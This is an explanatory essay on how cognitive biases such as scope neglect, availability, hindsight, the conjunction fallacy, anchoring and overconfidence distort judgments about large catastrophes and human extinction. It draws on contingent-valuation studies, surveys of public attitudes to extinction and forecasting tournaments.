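In 1991, researchers in two Georgia shopping malls asked people about waterfowl that land in ponds of waste oil and die. How much would their households pay for nets to cover the ponds? Some people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, while others read 20,000 or 200,000. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, reported these offers:

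| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Median offer | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

On average, shoppers would pay only $8 more to save a hundred times as many birds. Each average is uncertain by roughly $15 to $22 either way, so they may not have responded to the number of birds at all.

These may not have been real prices, though. The researchers discarded 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or objected to paying. In a companion experiment on oil spills, people who named their own price offered more to deal with small spills alone than with spills of every size. When the researchers instead asked people whether they would pay a specific price, 34% of those asked about the highest, $1,000, said yes. Only 3% of those who named their own price offered that much. Many of them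 were probably making up a number on the spot.

The economist Michael Hanemann also pointed out that the bird questionnaires gave the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population. Someone who went by the percentages might well have thought all three losses were small.

The answer mattered in court after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Exxon faced claims for harm to wildlife, including its value to people who would never see it, and economists relied on surveys to estimate that value. Exxon hired Desvousges and his colleagues to examine such surveys, and they concluded that the method was unreliable. One of them, Kevin Boyle, later wrote that the company had not influenced what they studied or how they did it. The economist Richard Carson, who defended the surveys, had led one for the State of Alaska.

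In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) accepted that some surveys produce scope neglect but argued that careful design can avoid it. People may give the same answer for any number of birds if they doubt that the nets will ever arrive, or if they take the birds as a symbol of wildlife in general. They may also understand the situation better than the researchers do. If a survey offers to buy a habitat to save two of its five endangered species, people may assume that buying it will save all five.

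Carson also checked a claim by Kahneman, which Yudkowsky repeats, that Toronto residents would pay only a little more to protect all the lakes in Ontario than those in one small area. Carson worked out from Kahneman's own graph that they would pay about 50% more. That is still far from proportional, but economic theory only requires that people pay more for more of something they want, not that they pay proportionally more.

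### A 600-fold increase in risk

In another study that Yudkowsky cites, people responded only slightly to the size of a risk. *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell, 2000) describes a survey in Herrin, Illinois, a town of about 10,000 people, about chemicals that form when a town chlorinates its water. These chemicals slightly raise the risk of cancer 20 or 30 years later. Interviewers explained the risks carefully. They showed people a ladder of dangers and compared each one with smoking a number of cigarettes over a lifetime. A single airline flight was equivalent to two cigarettes, and working as a stuntman to 33,000.

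Better filters would prevent between 0.004 and 2.43 deaths a year per 100,000 people, depending on the version of the survey. (Yudkowsky prints these as deaths per 1,000, apparently by mistake.) In a town the size of Herrin, the lowest figure means saving one life every 2,500 years, and the highest means saving one every four years. The average amount people offered to pay rose from $3.78 for the lowest figure to $15.23 for the highest.

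Carson and Mitchell's statistical tests ruled out the idea that people had ignored the size of the risk. Yet the risk grew about 600-fold and the payment only fourfold. A power law fits these figures:

payment = k × risk^b

b = log(15.23 ÷ 3.78) ÷ log(2.43 ÷ 0.004) ≈ 0.22

With b at 0.22, a tenfold increase in risk multiplies payment by only about 1.65, and the risk must grow more than twentyfold for payment to double. If b were 1, payment would grow in proportion to the risk.

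Two data points aren't enough to establish the shape of the curve, and these also fit a logarithmic rule, in which every tenfold increase in risk adds about $4.10 to the offer. For a risk ten times the largest in the study, the power law predicts an offer of about $25 and the logarithmic rule about $19. Under either rule, people's offers would rise much more slowly than the risk.

Scope neglect can lead people to exaggerate small dangers as easily as to overlook large ones. The people of Herrin may have offered too much for the small reduction, rather than too little for the large one. If the town had 4,000 households and the offers were yearly, it would have been willing to pay about $38 million per life saved for the smallest reduction and about $250,000 for the largest.

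### Psychic numbing

Kahneman and his colleagues thought people in the bird study had pictured one oil-soaked bird and based their offers on how that image made them feel. Others have suggested that people pay for the satisfaction of doing something good, or that they have a fixed amount in mind for the environment and offer that amount whatever they are asked. All three explanations predict roughly the same offer for any number of birds, so the study's results don't show which is right.

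The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for the loss of feeling as the number of deaths grows. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had earlier used it to describe survivors of the Hiroshima bombing. Slovic compares the effect to how the senses work, since a candle is obvious in a dark room but makes no visible difference in sunlight. Similarly, the first death seems terrible, but an 88th hardly seems to add to 87.

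In a 1997 experiment by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people thought saving 4,500 refugees was more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. They may have gone by the proportion because it is easier to judge than a count. In another of Slovic's experiments, which Yudkowsky describes, people rated their support for airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 for equipment that would save 150 lives and 13.6 for equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives.

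Slovic has also argued that sympathy is strongest for one person and may start to fade at two. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that people gave more to a single identified victim than to victims described by statistics. People taught about this inconsistency gave less to the identified victim and no more to those described by statistics.

These findings have not replicated well. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records a 2024 replication by Maier and colleagues that found no effect. Their results suggest that identifying a victim explains at most about 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that identification increased contributions only when there was a single victim. A preregistered replication with 2,003 Americans found that people were no more willing to contribute to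 a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

The failures cast doubt on the claim that a name or a photograph moves people more than a statistic does. They don't show that people respond properly to large numbers, a separate question that other experiments have tested. If the pattern from Herrin held for deaths in general, which nobody has shown, the deaths of all eight billion people would cause only about seven times as much concern as the deaths of one million people in a city.

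### The last fifth of humanity

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most of them to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war that killed everyone would prevent all later generations from existing.

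Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked the public a similar question. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said which difference was greater, in effect judging whether killing the last fifth of humanity would be worse than killing the first four fifths. The researchers described those who thought killing the last fifth would be worse as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

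The researchers randomly divided the main study's 1,251 British participants into five groups. One group got the plain question. Another read about zebras instead of people, and a third about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them. A fourth got the plain question with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing everyone. The last group read that any survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future, free of war, crime and sadness. The researchers then repeated the study with 855 Americans.

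| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% |

Every increase over the plain question was statistically significant except the one for the sterility version in the American sample. Among Oxford students, who saw only two of the versions, the share rose from 37% with the plain question to 77% with the excellent future. Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the usual ranking and then answered the plain question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

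The majority's answer to the plain question isn't scope neglect. With eight billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion and the larger one 1.6 billion more. Anyone who counts only those deaths should say the first 6.4 billion deaths matter more.

The answer can change if people who might live later count too. Suppose survivors of the smaller catastrophe would have F descendants, and the loss of each descendant matters w times as much as a death today. Killing the last fifth is then worse if:

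1.6 billion + w × F > 6.4 billion

So w × F has to be more than 4.8 billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates humanity's potential at 10^16 future lives, or ten million billion. If F is that large, w only has to be greater than about one in two million. But if humanity would die out within a century anyway, after another 10 billion births, w has to be almost a half. Two people with the same moral views can therefore disagree about whether extinction is uniquely bad if they expect different futures. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, people who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse.

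Schubert and colleagues concluded that people given the plain question concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The effect of the reminder supports this, since it contained little that people couldn't have worked out themselves. However, some people who didn't see it may have assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of its members, which would make the two catastrophes much more alike. People may also have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted.

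People who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. That might mean careful thought leads to this view, but people who do well on such tests may also differ from others in their values.

### Important, but not most important

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people what society should do about the danger. In three of their five studies, participants said whether extinction within the next century would be good, bad or neither.

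| Sample | Bad | Good | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| China, 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| United States, 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 6.8% | 27.1% |

The reasons people endorsed most strongly for calling human extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died.

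The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% in both American surveys and 15% in the Chinese one, though the difference between the countries could have been due to chance. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About seven in ten Americans and nearly two thirds of the Chinese participants gave a threshold above their own estimate, so by their own standards extinction wasn't likely enough to make preventing it the highest priority.

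The answers depended heavily on whether the question mentioned other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 62.7% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. The median American also thought the world should spend 11% of its income on this, roughly what it now spends on healthcare. But when people in the 2024 survey ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

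People were split over where to rank extinction, which the average rank doesn't show. Their rankings varied more than they would have if everyone had ranked it at random, so many must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the highest priority. Everyone then answered the same question about extinction. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when people weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other current issues, the two groups gave it much the same priority. On a scale from −3 to +3, it scored 0.64 among those who had considered the city and 0.54 among the others.

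This might mean that people don't base their priorities on likelihood at all, but the experiment wasn't a very strong test. Thinking about the city reduced the share of people whose threshold was above their own estimate from 75.1% to 62.7%, so only about one person in eight had a new reason to put extinction first. If each of them had moved one point up the scale, the average would have risen by about 0.12. The actual difference was 0.10, and the study was too small to distinguish either figure from zero.

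In another experiment, half of 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, using examples such as a volcano that probably won't erupt but could kill thousands of people. Of those trained, 85.4% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction. Their priorities were almost identical to those of people without the training (−0.69 and −0.68), and their thresholds were about the same too. But they also thought extinction was less likely, with a median estimate of 5% instead of 12%, which may have offset any extra weight they gave to the size of the loss.

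### Is anyone making a mistake?

A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year for a century. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so Coleman's participants were right, by their own estimates, to rank extinction above car crashes. But nearly 5 million children a year die before age five. Someone who counts only deaths this century could reasonably put healthcare first, especially if doctors already know how to prevent many of those deaths, so the ranking alone is weak evidence of an error.

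The thresholds are harder to defend. Suppose a woman would make saving a city of one million the highest priority only if its destruction were certain, the most demanding threshold possible. That threshold amounts to one million expected deaths. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people, so a 1 in 8,000 chance of it amounts to the same number. By that measure, her threshold for extinction should be no higher than 0.0125%. The median threshold among people who had just considered the city was 9.5%, or 760 times as high.

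This comparison doesn't depend on the value of future generations, because it counts only people who would die in the disaster. Some of the gap may come from how people answer survey questions. Few people asked for a percentage think of typing 0.0125, and some may use 5% or 10% to mean "quite unlikely". But it would take a lot of rounding to produce a factor of 760, and scope neglect is a natural explanation for at least part of the gap.

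Other results may reflect values rather than mistakes. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so the loss of later generations adds no harm. This would explain why most people given Schubert's plain question did not find extinction uniquely bad. It explains the effect of the reminder less well, because someone who firmly held this view would already think the long term made no difference. About a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad after reading about the excellent future, and they are the most likely to hold this view. Even they would have no reason to discount the 400 million expected deaths, since those people would exist.

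People might also think that society should relieve present suffering before it guards against disasters that may never happen. Coleman and colleagues did not study this view properly, and admit that it could explain part of their results. It fits the high ranks of healthcare and poverty, and could explain why people's priorities did not change in the experiments. Learning to multiply gives someone no reason to change her priorities if she thinks a government must treat the sick first. But car crashes cause suffering now, and people ranked them last. The view also would not explain the gap between the thresholds for the city and for extinction, since both disasters lay in the future.

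Doubt about remedies could also make a large danger a low priority. Removing a 5% risk entirely would save 400 million lives in expectation, but a programme that removed a thousandth of it would save only 400,000. In the 2022 survey, 92.4% of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they might have had a reduction this small in mind. When Coleman and colleagues asked another group whether society could *meaningfully* reduce it, only 66.9% leaned towards yes. People also had much more faith in governments than in ordinary citizens. Doubts like these could justify ranking extinction below healthcare, but they are hard to reconcile with wanting to spend 11% of the world's income on preventing it. They are also irrelevant to Schubert's question, which was only about how bad extinction would be.

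ORI's *The End of the World* describes a project at the Oregon Research Institute that may help separate these explanations. Between 2025 and 2028, its researchers plan to ask nationally representative samples how much they want done about extinction, including when that means doing less about other global problems, and what actions they think are available.

Limited budgets matter most in the studies that asked people how much they would pay. A shopper who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds can't be expected to offer $8,000 to save 200,000, and a household in Herrin that kept its payments in proportion to the risk would have gone from $3.78 to about $2,300. People may also offer what they consider a fair share of the cost, which needn't rise with the number of birds if the ponds need the same nets. Still, a typical offer of $25 left plenty of room for an increase, and people didn't offer more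 to save more birds. A tight budget also can't explain how people rate the badness of an outcome or choose a threshold, because neither requires them to spend money.

*The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values* also defends the bird answers. An existence value is what people would pay for something to exist even if they never see or use it. A person may care a great deal that there are wild ducks but much less whether there are 40 million or 40.2 million, so saving another 200,000 would be worth little to her. The same attitude should make her care enormously about the last few ducks, because without them there would be none. In Schubert's British study, 44% of those asked about zebras thought losing the last fifth would be worse than losing the first four fifths, but only 23% of those asked the plain question about humans did.

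## Misjudging the probability of something that has never happened

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction this way because it has never happened. People rely instead on memories of smaller disasters, imagined scenarios, figures they have heard and experts' arguments. Any of these can make an estimate too high or too low, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

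### The worst flood anyone remembers

The availability heuristic, described in the first section, is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various things cause death. People thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also wrongly thought murder was more common than death from diabetes or stomach cancer. Combs and Slovic later compared these errors with how often two newspapers reported each kind of death, and found a close match (correlations of 0.85 and 0.89). The news may have caused the errors, or murder may interest both readers and editors.

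Memory can also make a danger seem too small. Robert Kates, who studied flood plains, wrote in 1962 that people living on them were "very much prisoners of their experience". They treated the worst flood they had recently lived through as the worst they needed to worry about.

Suppose a family has lived beside a river for thirty years. If the river and the climate stay the same, the worst flood of the next thirty years is as likely as not to be worse than any they have seen. A wall as high as the worst flood they remember therefore has only an even chance of keeping the water out for that long. They have probably never seen a flood of the size that comes once a century on average, because there is a 74% chance that a given thirty years will pass without one.

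Dams and levees can make the mistake more harmful. They prevent small floods and seem to give people a false sense of security, so people take fewer precautions, according to a 1978 study by Burton and colleagues. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly damage goes up.

People who treat the Second World War as the worst thing that can happen to humanity are making the same mistake as people on a flood plain who expect no flood worse than those they remember. A disaster could kill a hundred times as many people as the war did. Yudkowsky notes that a huge volcanic eruption at Toba, in what is now Indonesia, may have left only a few thousand people alive about 75,000 years ago. Later archaeological finds have cast doubt on whether the population fell that far, but even if it did, nobody remembers it.

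Availability can also make extinction seem more likely. No one remembers human extinction, but films often depict it, and people can mistake those films for precedents. Participants in the 1978 study also overestimated how often people die from rare, dramatic causes. Since availability could explain an error in either direction, blaming it for a particular estimate requires finding out what the person who made the estimate recalled.

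### Disasters that look obvious afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975, Fischhoff gave students an account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who had been told that a particular outcome happened gave it a substantially higher probability than students who hadn't been told the result.

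Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) based an experiment on a real court case. A city had decided not to hire anyone to watch a drawbridge, which could become blocked and cause a flood. Participants heard that the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood and received instructions to avoid hindsight bias, but 56% still found the city negligent.

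A juror who hears that a flood happened should raise her estimate of how likely it was. Suppose she thinks the chance was either 2% or 20%, and finds the two equally plausible before she hears of the flood. A flood is ten times as likely if the chance was 20%, so once she hears of one, she should be about 91% sure that 20% was right. But she has to decide what the city could have foreseen, and the city didn't have this evidence beforehand.

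People look back on pandemics, wars and financial crashes, although nobody will look back on human extinction. If these past disasters seem obvious in retrospect, people will expect clear warnings before the next one. They may also prepare too narrowly, as when American officials banned box-cutters from planes after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Yudkowsky thought people should have learned the more general lesson that surprises happen and are worth preparing for even when nobody has predicted them.

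Hindsight also makes prevention look easier than it would have been. Before a disaster, engineers might have fifty warnings that all look equally serious. They would have to act on all fifty to be sure of preventing the disaster, but afterwards it seems that they only had to act on one.

### Scenarios with many steps

People often judge how likely an unfamiliar danger is by imagining how it could happen. Added details can make a scenario, such as a story about the end of the world, seem more probable, even though the detailed version cannot be more probable than the simpler one, which is true whenever the detailed one is. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

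In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 88 students to rank statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Incentives and group discussion later reduced this error, as described in the first section.

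Professional forecasters have also judged a scenario more probable when it included an extra event. At a forecasting congress, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations that year. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although its scenario was a special case of the first group's.

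An invasion would give the two countries a reason to break off relations, so mentioning one makes the story easier to believe. The first group may instead have guessed too low because they didn't think of a reason for a break. Since different people answered the two questions, the experiment shows that the answers conflict but not which group was further from the truth.

A frightening scenario can gain plausibility in this way. Someone might predict that terrorists will recruit a virologist, obtain a virus, make it deadlier, test it, keep it secret, release it in many cities and outrun every vaccine. Each step may sound likely once the ones before it have happened. But if each has a 90% chance, the chance of all seven is:

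0.9^7 = 48%

People tend to overestimate the probability that every event in a chain will happen. They also tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several unlikely events will happen, as they did in Bar-Hillel's bets on marbles. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one will happen is 52%. Extinction could happen in many ways, so a person may overestimate the probability of each detailed scenario and still underestimate the total probability of extinction.

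Reassurances can mislead people for the same reason. Yudkowsky imagines someone who isn't worried about war fought with nanotechnology. This person expects a United Nations commission to develop the technology first and stop it spreading until there is a defence against every possible attack, and expects that defence to keep working indefinitely. The detail makes the plan sound thorough, but the plan fails if any part of it fails.

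Seven safeguards that must all work give far less protection than seven backups. Suppose each safeguard works 90% of the time and they fail independently. If disaster follows when any one fails, disaster is more likely than not. If any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 million. An official who lists seven safeguards should therefore explain whether all of them must work or only one.

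Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give an answer that is much too low. The pseudonymous blogger titotal recalls in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed that Trump had to survive six more stages of the contest, with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore the connections between the stages.

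Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 5% chance. Judged separately, the chance of passing each stage is 50%. Multiplying these gives a 1.6% chance of passing all six, but the true figure is about 37%, because a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong. A person can make almost any danger look negligible by dividing it into enough steps and ignoring how one step affects the likelihood of the next. People can avoid this by estimating each step as if the earlier ones had already happened, and adding the chances of any other routes to the same disaster.

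### Percentages and long odds

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just considered, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel in front of their subjects, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 45% when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25% when it stopped at a low number. Asking whether Einstein first visited the United States before or after 1215, an absurd date, affected people's estimates of the year as much as asking about a plausible date.

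Interviewers can anchor experts without meaning to. If they ask for a best guess and then for the highest and lowest plausible values, the expert tends to start from the guess and adjust too little from it. Yudkowsky says that the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power, used this method.

A similar problem may affect surveys about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" and gave them examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

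| Event by 2100 | Percentage question | "1 in X" question with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimated probability of extinction was 750,000 times lower in the second survey, which reduces the expected number of deaths from 400 million to about 530. A government could reasonably spend a very large sum on preventing extinction if it relied on the first estimate, and nothing if it relied on the second.

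As titotal points out, this doesn't show that the lower figure is right. The examples may have anchored people to tiny probabilities, but the percentage format may also have anchored people to larger ones, because they mostly use whole percentages between 1 and 100 in everyday life and rarely write 0.00001%. At least one set of answers must be far off, and perhaps both are. The 5% estimates in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues may depend on the format in the same way.

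The follow-up survey both changed the format and added examples, so it can't show which change mattered more. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group unlikely examples written as percentages and another group the "1 in X" format with only likely examples, such as rolling a six. They could also put the same questions to experts, who may have firmer views but would still need some basis for choosing a number.

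The "1 in X" format can be confusing even without an anchor. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is larger than a 1 in 500 chance, because 700 is the larger number. Risks are easier to compare when they are given out of the same total. The two median estimates of the chance of extinction, for example, are 50 million in a billion and 67 in a billion.

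### A tournament about extinction

People with more knowledge or better forecasting records might give more reliable answers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 of them for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, people who had done well in earlier contests to predict near-term events. Most of the others were experts on particular dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war.

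Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them with people of their own kind, after which the organisers merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and discussions. Participants could change their answers after each stage. The median final answers included:

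| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 3.62% | 8.14% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

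The medians also don't show how widely individuals disagree. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares high and low estimates of yearly extinction risk in four categories. Even excluding people who answered zero, the estimate at the 95th percentile was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the one at the 5th percentile. The choice of averaging method changed the combined estimate by a factor of 12 to 179.

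These differences matter for policy. Clancy used the tournament to study whether faster science is worth the danger of new biological weapons. By his estimate, the experts' forecasts imply 140 times as much extinction risk per year as the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figures would be a reason not to speed up science if the long-run future were worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' forecasts.

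Forecasting tournaments normally score predictions once the outcome is known. Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers of one tournament also rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a version of this called Reciprocal Scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgments. This gives people a reason to think carefully about questions that won't be answered for decades, but a group that shares a mistaken belief could score very well.

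By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, so the organisers could check some of the shorter-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes respectively, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

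The experts did better on AI. Across four questions about AI tests, they gave an average probability of about 25% to what happened, while the superforecasters gave about 10%. This favours the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, but all four questions depended partly on the same thing, so the result is closer to one success than four. It is weaker evidence about extinction, since someone could expect AI to improve quickly and still think it will be safe.

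The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would also correctly predict "no extinction" every year until extinction happened, so accuracy on such questions is little evidence of who is right about extinction.

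### Are the experts just pessimists?

According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for others too. Some people take this as evidence that the pessimists are biased:

1. AI, nuclear war and pandemics are very different dangers.
2. Learning that one of them is serious gives little reason to think the others are.
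3. People who give a high figure for one tend to give high figures for all of them.
4. Therefore, their estimates probably reflect a gloomy outlook more than knowledge of each danger.

The second premise is doubtful. The chance of extinction from any of these dangers depends partly on how well governments cooperate and how easily survivors could rebuild. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile should therefore assign a higher probability to extinction from each of them. The dangers can also contribute to each other, for example if AI helps people design viruses.

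Even if a general outlook explains the pattern, people who give low figures for everything might be just as biased as people who give high ones, and a correlation can't show which group is closer to the truth. Part of the correlation may reflect how people use small numbers rather than what they believe about danger. Someone who never writes a figure below 1% will look pessimistic about every unlikely event compared with someone who is willing to write 0.001%.

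The experts may have been pessimistic before they became experts, since people who think extinction is likely have more reason to study it. Their agreement with each other is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen their subject at random. Superforecasters may be biased in the other direction, because they earned their reputation on short-term questions. If the status quo usually held, the contests may have favoured people who expect little to change.

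Asteroids would be a better test because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. If people who give high figures for AI also overestimate the risk from asteroids by a wide margin, they probably do have a general bias. If their asteroid estimates are accurate, their worries about AI are less likely to come from a gloomy temperament.

### A million to one

People who give an event a very small probability often claim more certainty than their knowledge supports. In a 1977 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. At odds of up to 3 to 1, people were reasonably well calibrated. At higher odds, they were right much less often than their odds implied.

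| Stated odds of being right | Accuracy if well calibrated | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | At least 99.9999% | 90% |

In one study, people who thought they had less than one chance in a million of being wrong were wrong one time in ten. But some of the questions were unusually misleading. For example, 30% of people gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that murder was more common than suicide, when the reverse is true. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found in 1991 that overconfidence largely disappeared when they chose questions at random. In a three-year political forecasting tournament, thousands of forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, though by more in their most confident forecasts.

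Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert says "a million to one" without good data or a well-tested model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He admits that this isn't an exact conversion, and he makes an exception for figures strictly calculated in a well-understood system. A lottery ticket can have a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and lottery operators would go broke if such calculations were wrong.

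But treating every small probability as overconfident is also a mistake. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to say 1%, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ed has assumed that an event he knows nothing about must have a substantial chance of happening.

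Ed could have noticed a problem without knowing any geology. If he gives each of forty disasters he knows nothing about a 5% chance of happening in the next fifty years, he should expect about two of them in that time. He can compare that with how many disasters of this kind happened in the last fifty years. This check works less well for new technologies, because the last fifty years may be a poor guide to the next fifty.

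Having plenty of data doesn't always solve the problem either. titotal describes researchers who collected more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found a regular pattern in how many people each one killed. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over the next fifty years. But the pattern held only up to attacks with thousands of deaths, and extinction would kill millions of times as many. A slight departure from the pattern could make the chance a thousand times lower, and new weapons could make it much higher, so the data are very weak evidence about extinction even though they are good evidence about ordinary terrorism.

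### When a safety argument may be wrong

Suppose scientists publish a careful report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The total has to include the possibility that it isn't:

total risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

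Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

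This correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, since adding one in a million to a 10% chance of a flood makes almost no difference. It matters when the stated risk is much smaller than the chance of a mistake, and when so many people could die that even one in a million is worth worrying about.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The scientific theory may be wrong, the model that applies it may leave something out, or someone may miscalculate. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. Their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the test released the energy of 15 million tons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

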